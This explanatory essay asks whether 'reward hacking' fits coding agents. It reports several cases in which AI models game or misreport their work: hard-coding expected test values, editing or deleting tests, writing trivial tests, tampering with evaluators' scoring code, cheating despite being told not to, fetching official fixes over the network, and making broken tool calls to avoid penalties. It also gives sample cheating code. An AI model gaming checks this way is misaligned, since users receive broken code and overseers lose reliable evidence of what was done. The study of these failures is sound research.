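# Reward hacking in coding agents, and whether the term fits language models not trained with reinforcement learning

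## What does it look like when a coding agent's tests pass but the work is not done?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through tools. A person describes a task in ordinary words, and the program around the model lets it repeatedly read files, edit them, run commands and see the results until it reports that it has finished. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* defines such an agent more briefly as a model that "runs in a loop and uses tools". OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor are coding agents. People use them to fix bugs, add features and write the tests that should show whether the code works.

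Coding agents sometimes make tests pass without finishing the work, by copying the expected answers into the program, changing the tests, or writing tests that cannot fail. Many researchers call all of this "reward hacking". The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores what a model does and changes the model so that it earns higher scores. Other researchers would reserve the term for behaviour that such scoring produced. To follow this disagreement, readers need to know what the behaviour looks like in code and which stages of a model's training use scores.

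### One function and its tests

A coding agent might be given the small task of writing a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value when the numbers are sorted, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. A correct solution in Python takes six lines.

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
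    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the answer the programmer expects. The comparison is the assertion. If it comes out false, the test fails. Two unit tests for the median might be:

```python
def test_odd():
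    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2

def test_even():
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The user wants a function that works correctly for every list. This is the goal, meaning what the developer or user wants done, whether or not anything measures it. The tests are a proxy, a measured stand-in for the goal, and they check only two lists. The proxy usually works well enough, because the obvious way to pass both tests is to write the function the user wants. But a wrong program can also pass if it fails only on inputs the tests don't check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), which studies what happens when a model tries the same problem many times, treats such programs as false positives of the tests.

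Now suppose that the agent's first attempt forgets to sort the list and simply returns whatever stands in the middle position. For the list 3, 1, 2 it returns 1 instead of 2, and for 4, 1, 3, 2 it returns 3 instead of 2.5. Both tests fail. The agent can go back and add the sorting. It can also hard-code the expected outputs:

```python
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
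    if numbers == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
```

Both tests pass, and for any other list the function returns nothing. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released in early 2025, Anthropic reports that the model occasionally did the same thing, returning the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution. It typically did this after trying several general solutions that failed the tests, and it often added a comment marking the code as a special case for a named test. These comments disclosed the shortcut, which is a reason to be careful about inferring that the model intended to deceive anyone.

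Hiding some tests from the agent can catch hard-coding, since a function that only returns stored answers to the visible tests will fail on the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) deliberately designed to make cheating easy. It looks for cheating with hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a second language model that judges the solution. The judging model did very well on unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

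The agent can also leave the faulty function alone and edit the test:

```python
def test_odd():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 1
```

This test passes only if the function is wrong. An agent can also delete the test, so that the suite passes with the function still wrong. Anthropic saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet change tests to match its code's output. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares code changes by agents and by people, cites other reports of agents editing expected values and deleting tests, though its own data do not settle whether agents weaken tests more often than human developers do. Editing a test is sometimes the right fix, because tests contain mistakes and requirements change. The edit above is a failure because the user still wanted a median.

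If the user has asked for the tests as well as the function, the agent has a third option, which is to write a trivial test, one that passes whatever the code does:

```python
def test_median():
    assert True
```

*ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs from scratch, includes rules for automatically catching useless tests. The rules cover tests with no assertion, tests whose body is a single instruction to do nothing, tests that catch and discard their own failures, and tests that write the file of correct answers and then compare the program against it.

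Other tests look respectable but miss faults they should catch. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, checks a test by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether the test then fails. In a document management program, it replaced the entire body of a mail-handling function with a line that returns 0. GPT-5.4 had written a test for a mailbox that holds only messages already seen. The working function also returns 0 in that case, so all three of the test's assertions still passed. The test is not strictly trivial, since it might catch some other fault, and nothing in it suggests an attempt to cheat. *SWE Atlas* attributes the weakness to a habit of testing the case where everything goes smoothly.

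Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for such weakness in public code. They sorted 86,156 changes to test files by five commercial agents according to what the added lines check, and found that 80.2% contained a weak check or none. This figure overstates the problem, because a change without an assertion may belong to a file that already has plenty. Among newly created files, which have no earlier assertions, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Banik and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models wrote assertions that record what a program does rather than what it should do. For example, a model that runs the unsorted median function, gets 1, and writes a test that expects 1 has produced the same test as the edited one shown above.

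### Where a reward comes in

How a model learns to produce any of this depends on its training, which happens in stages. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and all training changes them.

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text and code. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure changes the weights to make the actual next token more probable, which lowers −log *p*(next token | everything before it). This stage uses no reward. The procedure treats whatever somebody wrote as the right answer and measures the model's distance from it, so if public code is full of empty tests, the model learns to predict empty tests.

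Developers of coding models now often add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on data closer to the work the model will do. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that several leading models used hundreds of billions of tokens of long, agent-style data at this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate good answers to questions and records of agents that completed their tasks. Both stages train the model by prediction, without a reward.

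Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The model produces an output *y*, something outside the model assigns it a number *r*(*y*), called the reward, and the training procedure changes the weights to raise the average reward over the outputs the model is likely to produce. The reward scores what the model produced but doesn't give it a correct answer to copy.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the median task and two pass the tests. Passing attempts get 1 and failing attempts get 0, so the average is 0.25. One common version of the method then raises the probability of each passing attempt in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and lowers that of each failing attempt in proportion to 0.25. If one of the two passing attempts is the hard-coded function, it gets the same upward push as the genuine solution, because the calculation doesn't distinguish between them.

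In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning on checkable results, a program checks the output to determine the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for these later stages, gives its coding agent a reward of 1.0 if all the tests pass at the end and 0.0 otherwise, with no credit for intermediate steps. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of training across roughly 120,000 practice environments, where an agent edits files, runs commands and is rewarded based on unit tests. Some developers use both kinds of reward. The model in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, then reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and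 finally on agent tasks. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes preferring objective checks and falling back on a learned reward model where no clean answer existed.

Passing tests is a proxy for finished work in all of these settings, and also when a user runs a coding agent without training it. It becomes a reward only when a training procedure converts the test results into a number and uses that number to change the model's weights.

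A deployed model normally receives no reward, and its weights stay fixed while people use it. When a user's tests pass, the result enters the model's input as text, but no number goes back to a training procedure. The model may still behave as it does because of rewards it received in training.

Some coding models do learn from their users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its model Composer and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The engineers at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, such as a garbled request to read a file. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do so. The engineers then counted broken calls as failures. Even here, the reward changes the next version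 of the model, not the one the user is working with, and Jackson and colleagues say that coding models still do most of their learning in simulated environments.

### How one current model learned to code

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) shows how the stages fit together. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba started from a pretrained general model with 80 billion weights and mid-trained it on trillions of tokens. About 600 billion of these tokens were code from whole repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history). The team also included recorded sessions of a larger Qwen model working through coding tasks, but removed the sessions that failed.

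In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage that followed, the team filtered examples by running the proposed code and had a judging model compare answers in pairs and rank them. This stage therefore involved a score, but the team used it to choose which answers the model would imitate, which makes it hard to classify as either imitation or reward.

The team made four specialists from the SFT model. Two of them, one for web development and one for work inside code editors and command lines, learned mainly from filtered examples. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning. One solved self-contained coding problems for rewards from unit tests. Other models wrote the tests, and the team kept those that enough independently generated solutions agreed with. The other worked as an agent in real repositories, and its reward depended on completing the whole task, with penalties for running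 out of turns and for malformed tool calls. The report describes no use of human ratings in the reinforcement learning. Finally, the team produced the model that people download by distilling the four specialists into the SFT model, using all four, including the two trained with reinforcement learning, as its teachers.

To build practice tasks, the team had agents write scripts that tell the buggy version of a repository from the repaired one. Some of the scripts did no real checking, so the team had to filter them out. During reinforcement learning in repositories, agents found the official repair instead of writing one, even though the team had removed the obvious traces of it from the project history. Later in training, agents reconnected the local copy to GitHub, which hosts the original, or downloaded the project again. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to the repository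 with a word for network access, and it reports, from its own reading of the sessions, that this almost eliminated the behaviour.

### Five cases

The same few lines of bad code can thus have quite different histories. Five cases keep the histories apart.

In Case A, an agent hard-codes outputs during reinforcement learning. The tests pass, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the update makes hard-coding more likely next time. Anthropic says this is how Claude 3.7 Sonnet came to special-case tests, a behavior its automated classifiers found in the training transcripts. Outsiders cannot check this account, but Anthropic is in the best position to know how its own model was trained.

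In case B, a user asks the model from case A, now in use, to debug a program with a failing test, and the model deletes the test. A programmer tells a similar story in Massively Parallel Procrastination's *That time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026). Claude removed a single assertion one day and a whole test file the next, and on the third day the programmer stopped it just before it ran a command to delete everything with "test" in its name. No reward was on offer, and a user cannot see whether some reward in training had favoured such deletions.

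In Case C, the same model takes part in an outside evaluation and tampers with the program that computes its score. The score goes up but doesn't affect the model's weights, because the evaluators aren't training it. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the evaluation group METR saw models modify tests or scoring code in this way, often successfully, and *EvilGenie* records explicit cases from both Codex and Claude Code. NIST uses "reward hacking" for this behavior in training and "cheating" for it in evaluations. It counts any solution that goes against the evaluator's intent as cheating, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

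In Case D, a different model has been through only pretraining and SFT, so it has never been trained on a reward. A user asks it for tests, and it writes trivial ones. This case is hypothetical, because Banik and colleagues studied commercial agents and the data do not sort them by training. They suggest that agents learn the form of a test file, its imports and function names, more readily than they learn to work out the right output, and that explanation would fit this case too.

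In case E, someone samples many programs for the same task from case D's imitation-only model, runs the tests on each and keeps one that passes. The program they keep is hard-coded. Again no weights change, but the tests were clearly used to select the program. Suppose that the model never solves the task properly and hard-codes the answers in 1% of attempts. A single attempt will almost always be an honest failure. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one hard-coded program is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and whenever that happens a hard-coded program will be kept, since nothing else passes.

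Better models do not remove the problem in case E. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that programs that passed the tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger models get past fixed checks more often. These findings can both be true if stronger models make fewer mistakes but their remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

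Which of the five are reward hacking?

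## What did "reward hacking" mean before language models?

The definitions that researchers still cite are older than coding agents, and their examples are mostly cleaning robots, video games and evolved circuits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five research problems about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had a task in mind but the system did something harmful and unexpected. It traces reward hacking to a wrong objective function. An objective function assigns a number to what a system does, and the designer sets up the system to maximise that number. Reward hacking is possible when the function has an easy solution that maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

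"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. Without any malfunction, a robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes.

Taken literally, this definition requires a written objective, an intention behind it, and a solution that satisfies the objective but defeats the intention. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues say they discuss reinforcement learning agents and supervised systems for concreteness, and that similar problems probably arise elsewhere. One of their real examples comes from a genetic algorithm, which produces many variants of a design, scores them, and breeds new variants from the best. The algorithm was supposed to evolve a circuit that keeps time, but it evolved a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

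However, much of the surrounding discussion assumes an agent that wants reward. The paper warns that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". This warning concerns reward seeking, which means choosing actions because they are expected to bring reward. The evolved circuit still counts as an example of reward hacking, although it had no expectation of reward.

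Amodei and colleagues list six sources of reward hacking. A cleaning robot may see only part of the office. A complicated system has more bugs to exploit. A learned reward function may give absurdly high scores to odd inputs. An advertising system that prints popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still. A capable agent might interfere with the sensor or computer that produces its reward, which researchers call wireheading. The sixth source, which matters most for coding agents, is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. An office robot that uses more bleach may normally do more cleaning, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests can pass them without writing correct code.

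OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an example that later papers often cite, a reinforcement learning agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players usually try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The developers had assumed that the score would reflect racing well. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

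The score was both a proxy for finishing the race and the reward used in training, so the boat example doesn't show whether the term requires a training reward or only a proxy. Clark and Amodei suggest, as one remedy, dropping the reward and having the agent imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish. This works if the players do what the designer wants.

### Evolved programs and other cases without reinforcement learning

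By 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, was keeping a public list of such cases under the name "specification gaming". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define this in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead. Their definition also covers people, such as a student who copies another student's homework to get the marks.

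Several entries on the list involve no reinforcement learning, and some of those concern code. Boing Boing's report on the list describes GenProg, which used a genetic algorithm to repair bugs. Success was measured by comparing the repaired program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing. *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018), which summarizes a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, describes another attempt at automatic repair, this time of a sorting program. The tests checked only that the output's elements were in order, and the evolved repair always returned an empty list.

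These two cases closely resemble what coding agents do now. GenProg removed the standard its work had to meet, like an agent that deletes a failing test. In the empty-list case, the solution left the tests intact but exploited what they didn't check, like a hard-coded median function. These entries are evidence against the claim that researchers only recently stretched the vocabulary to cover systems without reinforcement learning.

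Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses the term "reward hacking" for evolution, although Krakovna chose a different term, perhaps to avoid the word "reward". In Lehman's account, the fitness function (the score by which an evolutionary algorithm selects its variants) specifies the goal poorly, so evolution can maximise fitness in an unexpected and undesirable way. He says that most people who work with such algorithms know the problem from experience. He distinguishes it from a negative side effect, where the system achieves its goal but does damage on the way, such as a robot that reaches its destination but knocks over a vase. By this distinction, an agent that hard-codes the answers for a median function has hacked the reward, while one that writes a correct function but overwrites an unrelated file has caused a side effect.

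The list also includes image classifiers, which fit less well. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) describes a model that was supposed to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones but had instead learned that its examples alternated between the two. Another model rated skin lesions as more likely to be cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. Both had learned a pattern that held in their data but was useless or misleading elsewhere. If that is enough for specification gaming, then many ordinary failures to generalise also qualify, and the term loses most of its usefulness.

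Krakovna and colleagues allow for such cases because they understand "task specification" broadly, to include the reward, the training environment and any extra rewards for progress along the way. They also admit that nobody has an objective way to separate gaming from welcome ingenuity. Their example of welcome ingenuity is Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised experts and proved pivotal to the game. Coding has the same difficulty. A median function that simply calls Python's statistics library passes the tests and works for every list. It would please an employer but might annoy a teacher who had set the function as an exercise, because the two have different goals.

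Researchers still use the vocabulary broadly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Krakovna and Lehman, collects 26 anecdotes from several branches of machine learning. It distinguishes gaming a training signal from breaking the intended limits of a training environment. It also states that models trained with reinforcement learning are exceptionally prone to hacking objectives and breaking constraints, and cites the 2016 and 2020 papers among its support. Those papers describe and classify cases, but neither compares how often the behaviour occurs after different kinds of training.

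### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

An agent can get an undeserved reward by exploiting errors in its reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, or by interfering with whatever applies that rule. Early papers did not always separate the two. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presented a set of small artificial worlds for testing agents, used "reward gaming" for both introducing errors into a reward function and exploiting errors already there.

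*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) more clearly separates two kinds of reward hacking, which it describes as getting more reward than intended through loopholes in the process that determines the reward. In reward gaming, the reward function itself gives a high score to something undesirable. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the computation of the reward, for example by altering the human feedback, the observations that the reward depends on, the code, or the memory location where the reward is stored.

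The paper's example of gaming comes from Atari games. Researchers trained a model to predict how much reward a player deserved, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on its predictions. The agent's predicted performance rose while its real game score fell sharply. The paper's example of tampering is more speculative. A bug in Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. The paper called existing examples of tampering somewhat contrived. Tampering has become much more ordinary with coding agents, because they often have permission to edit the files that check their work.

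If passing tests is the training reward, a median function with hard-coded answers games the reward, and changing the expected value in a test tampers with it. A developer can make hard-coding more difficult with more varied tests, but these don't help if the agent can delete them. The developer can prevent edits by making the test files read-only.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study only tampering. They describe reward hacking and specification gaming as wider topics, which cover cases where an agent gets unintended reward for any reason. In their account, a designer setting up a reward relies on certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the reward's source code alone, and the agent tampers with the reward function if it causes one of these conditions to fail. By this definition, an agent that changes the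 expected value in a test is tampering only if the developer relied on the tests staying as written, which separates test edits that cheat from those that are the right fix.

Everitt and colleagues also define a reinforcement learning agent unusually broadly, as any agent that optimises a reward signal. Under this definition, a system that achieved a high reward by planning, without changing any weights, would be a reinforcement learning agent. Two people could therefore agree that reward hacking requires reinforcement learning but disagree about which systems can do it.

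Some researchers doubt that the line between gaming and tampering is sharp. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They argue that a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering, provided that its inputs reflect the effects of tampering. For example, a training program could check whether the test files have changed and give a reward of 0 if they have. Without this check, one can describe a successful edit as tampering with the tests or as exploiting a reward function that ignores edits. The name of the general problem was also unsettled, since the conference version of the paper is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

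### A formal definition, with numbers

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as the first formal one. It uses the idea of a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function assigns numbers to what happens, and the expected return of a policy, written *J*(π), is the average total reward from following it (usually with later rewards counting for less). Take two reward functions, *R*₁ and *R*₂, and a set of policies Π in some environment. The two functions are hackable relative to Π if it contains two policies π and π′ such that

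*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A proxy reward *R*₁ is hackable with respect to the true reward *R*₂, which expresses the goal, if some change of policy from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose there are only three policies for the median task. The honest policy always tries to write a general function. It succeeds in 60% of attempts and leaves the tests failing in the rest. The hard-coding policy always returns the stored answers. The third policy submits nothing. The proxy reward is 1 if the two visible tests pass and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if the function works for every list and 0 otherwise.

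| Policy | Expected proxy return | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hard-coding | 1 | 0 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 |

Switching from the honest policy to hard-coding raises the proxy return from 0.6 to 1 and lowers the true return from 0.6 to 0, so the proxy is hackable. Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are available. If the agent cannot hard-code, its only options are the honest policy and giving up. The honest policy is better on both measures, so the same tests are then an unhackable proxy.

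If the honest policy is missing instead, the proxy is also unhackable, even though the agent gets the full proxy reward for a useless function. Changing from giving up to hard-coding raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but leaves the true return at 0, and the definition requires the true return to fall. A user who would rather hear that the task had failed than receive a fake solution could give hard-coding a true reward below 0, which would make the proxy hackable again.

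This definition concerns two reward functions, a set of policies and an environment. It doesn't specify a learning algorithm or require any training. It is met when a harmful change of policy is possible, whether or not any agent ever makes it. Skalse and colleagues describe optimising a proxy as any search process that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward. Their opening examples are the CoastRunners boat, the circuit that became a radio, and universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective.

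Although the paper's formal condition is as broad as it could be, people who prefer the narrow sense can still find support in the paper. It says such failures are called reward hacking "in the context of reinforcement learning", and it states its definitions in that field's standard mathematical framework.

The condition is also easy to meet. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, and it either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable. Under that proxy, cleaning just the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but a lower true return (1 against 2).

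The first proxy is safe for a robot with fixed choices, but it becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with a probability of 90% and does nothing else, for a return of 0.9 on both measures. Another always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The first policy has the higher proxy return but the lower true return. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For any finite set of policies, there is at least one unhackable pair of rewards outside these two cases.

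A language model's outputs are random, and no test suite ranks all possible ways of writing code exactly as a user would. Almost all test suites are therefore hackable by this standard, so a suite's being hackable is very weak evidence about whether a particular model will game it.

### A definition with a starting point

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) want a definition of reward hacking that better separates real cases from trivial ones. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward will do terribly by the true reward, but calling this reward hacking seems wrong, because the negated reward was never a reasonable proxy. There is also the question of how bad the result has to be, since a model that ends up mediocre after training on a proxy has not obviously hacked anything.

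Their answer to both problems is to compare everything with a base policy, which represents the behaviour that the designer had in mind or started from. The proxy *R̃* must have a positive correlation with the true reward *R* over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The correlation is

*r* = E[(*R̃* − mean of *R̃*)/σ(*R̃*) × (*R* − mean of *R*)/σ(*R*)] > 0,

where E is the average under the base policy and σ is the standard deviation. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, does worse than the base policy by the true reward:

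*J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π_base, *R*).

The proxy is hackable if a policy optimal for it does this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

Suppose a base model attempts the median task 100 times, and 30 attempts produce a correct function, 69 fail the tests and 1 passes by hard-coding the answers. The proxy reward, for passing the tests, averages 0.31, and the true reward, for a correct function, averages 0.30. The covariance of the two rewards is 0.30 − 0.31 × 0.30 = 0.207 and the product of their standard deviations is about 0.212, so their correlation is about 0.98, which makes the tests an excellent proxy for this model. If optimisation then produces a policy that always hard-codes the answers, the proxy return rises from 0.31 to 1 and the true return falls from 0.30 to 0,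 which is reward hacking.

Optimisation might instead produce a model that writes a correct function in 60 of 100 attempts and hard-codes the other 40. Its code always passes the tests, and its true return has doubled to 0.60. The proxy is still hackable, because a policy that always hard-codes would also be optimal for it. But this model isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though it hard-codes 40 times as often as before, because the definition judges the average result of a whole policy. People who discuss coding agents usually use the term for a single act, and many would call each of those 40 programs a reward hack.

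Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars could influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward was shorter commutes, and the proxy was average speed, which correlated with shorter commutes under normal driving. After the cars were trained with reinforcement learning on average speed, they blocked the ramps onto the motorway, so traffic already on it moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380. The language model environment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, which fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

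The true reward fell below the base policy's level in all five environments. This shows that the definition covers accepted examples of reward hacking, several of which came from earlier research, but it is weaker evidence that the definition excludes the right things. The "true" reward for the language model was itself a proxy. It came from a larger reward model, which the researchers didn't train on directly because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

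### What each definition requires

These definitions use some or all of four elements: a proxy, the goal it stands in for, an optimiser that searches for high values of the proxy, and a reward used in training. The definitions differ mainly on the last two.

| Source and term | Proxy | Goal | Optimiser | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, reward hacking | Required | Required | Implied, of any kind | Not required |
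| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reward hacking | Required | Required | An agent that gets reward | Assumed |
| Lehman, reward hacking | A fitness function | Required | Evolution | Not required |
| Everitt and colleagues, reward tampering | Required | Required | An agent that optimises reward | A reward, but not necessarily learning from it |
| Krakovna and colleagues, specification gaming | A literal specification | Required | Not required | Not required |
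| Skalse and colleagues, hackable rewards | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, reward hacking | Required, and correlated with the true reward | Required | Required, of any kind | Not required |

In every definition that involves an optimiser, the behaviour exploits the same proxy that the optimiser targets. The boat was trained on the score it ran up, and GenProg selected repairs using the comparison it defeated. A language model trained only to imitate text has also been optimised, but to predict the next token, and that training did not use test results.

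## Should the term be kept for behaviour that a training reward reinforced?

When GenProg deleted its file of correct answers, it scored better on the comparison used to choose between its repairs. A coding agent that deletes a user's failing test does much the same thing, but usually nobody is scoring it. In April 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, complained that people were calling such behaviour reward hacking anyway. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) takes a similar view and credits him with making the distinction earlier.

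In the narrow sense, reward hacking is unwanted behaviour that scores highly on the reward used to train the model. In the broad sense, it is any behaviour that does well on a proxy and badly on the goal, however the model learned it. Both sides agree that the agents misbehave, but disagree about whether the word "reward" should imply something about how the agent was trained.

### What does a deleted test score highly on?

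Byrnes's example was o3, an OpenAI model that had deleted a unit test while working for a user. He asked which objective it was scoring highly on. It can't be the user's opinion of the work, because the user didn't want cheating. It can't be the wording of the request either, because nobody would describe deleting a test as debugging the code. If a user writes "don't cheat" in the prompt and the model cheats anyway, it has done the opposite of what was specified, and Byrnes thought everyone should at least agree not to call that reward hacking or specification gaming.

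METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that on one task, o3 still cheated in most of 20 runs when METR added the instruction "Please do not cheat".

Byrnes's question doesn't require a training reward. He accepts the older examples from evolutionary algorithms because an objective does give those results a high score. GenProg and the CoastRunners boat therefore qualify. Case C also appears to qualify, since an agent that tampers with an outside evaluator's scoring program does get a higher score. Case B, the deleted test in a user's own project, may not qualify.

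One definition that supports the broader use of the term does not mention training. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, which a researcher called Kei posted in April 2025, applies the term to actions that perform well on the proxy, "the literal way that we evaluate how good the model's behavior is", but poorly on the goal.

A critic of Byrnes used the same distinction between goal and proxy to explain what had changed since the boat example. In older reinforcement learning, the goal stayed in the researcher's head and the proxy was the reward. People now write the goal into a prompt. The proxy is the reward during training and the scoring function during an evaluation, but the critic conceded that it is often undefined when someone simply asks an agent for help.

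In case B there are at least three things one could call the proxy, and they give different results.

| Candidate proxy | Agent deletes the test and hides it | Agent deletes the test and says so |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining tests pass | Does well | Does well |
| The user believes the work is done | Does well | Probably does badly |
| The result matches the words of the request | Does badly | Does badly |

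Whether the deletion is reward hacking in Kei's sense therefore depends on which row one picks. The first row is convincing if the user relies on the tests, for example because the project accepts any change that passes them. The tests then stand in for somebody's judgement, and the agent's change is accepted because of them. The tests matter much less if the user reads every line before accepting it, and the first row doesn't apply if the project has no tests.

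Byrnes's critic was cautious about all three readings. The critic called passing the tests a borderline candidate, and admitted that it was "a bit sloppy" to use the term for behaviour that would have scored well if anyone had been running an evaluation. The critic was more inclined to accept the reading in the second row, where a model regularly produces work that users wrongly believe is finished. But even on that reading, an agent that edits tests without fooling the user isn't gaming a specification. The critic therefore concedes most of what Byrnes wanted to say about ordinary use.

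A prompt can also supply the proxy. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* reproduces an example in which a user asks for a haiku and says that the evaluation will count its syllables and nature words. The model answers with "tree" five times, then seven syllables made of "sky", "river" and "mountain", then "leaf" five times. This would score well whether or not anyone computes the score. A user who tells an agent to "make the tests pass" also supplies a proxy, though without meaning to. Hard-coding the median function's outputs satisfies that request literally without producing a function that returns the median.

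The broad sense therefore works well when somebody has set up or stated a measure, but badly when an agent ignores a plain request and there is no measure.

### Two phenomena under one name

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes separate names, the first of which is misspecified-reward exploitation. This happens when a model gets high reward during reinforcement learning through a strategy that the developers would have preferred the reward not to favour. If one can define a true reward at all, misspecified-reward exploitation is a property of the triple (*M*, *R*, *R*′), where *M* is the model at some point in training, *R* is the reward used to train it and *R*′ is the true reward. *M*'s behaviour scores highly on *R* and poorly on *R*′, so looking at the behaviour alone is not enough to identify it.

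Whether the label applies to the median function depends on the training reward. Suppose that a model writes a function that returns the two stored answers. If its training reward was 1 for passing those two visible tests, then *R* is 1, *R*′ is 0, and the label applies. If training instead ran every function on thousands of fresh random lists, hard-coding would have earned 0, so the reward could not have favoured it. The label then doesn't apply, although the code is the same and still passes the user's two tests.

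The second phenomenon is task gaming, which means cheating or taking shortcuts on a task set in the prompt, whatever the cause. One of the post's examples is code that returns an object that compares as equal to anything, so a test checking it against the right answer always passes. In another, a model writes that its response deserves a high score, to sway a second model that will grade it.

Exploiting a misspecified reward and cheating on a task often coincide, as in case A, where an agent hard-codes outputs during training and gets rewarded for it. But a model can exploit a misspecified reward without cheating on a task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells a case from OpenAI. The company had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but it scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins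 and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention them. The faulty reward produced behaviour OpenAI didn't want, but mentioning goblins wasn't a way of cheating on any task a user had set.

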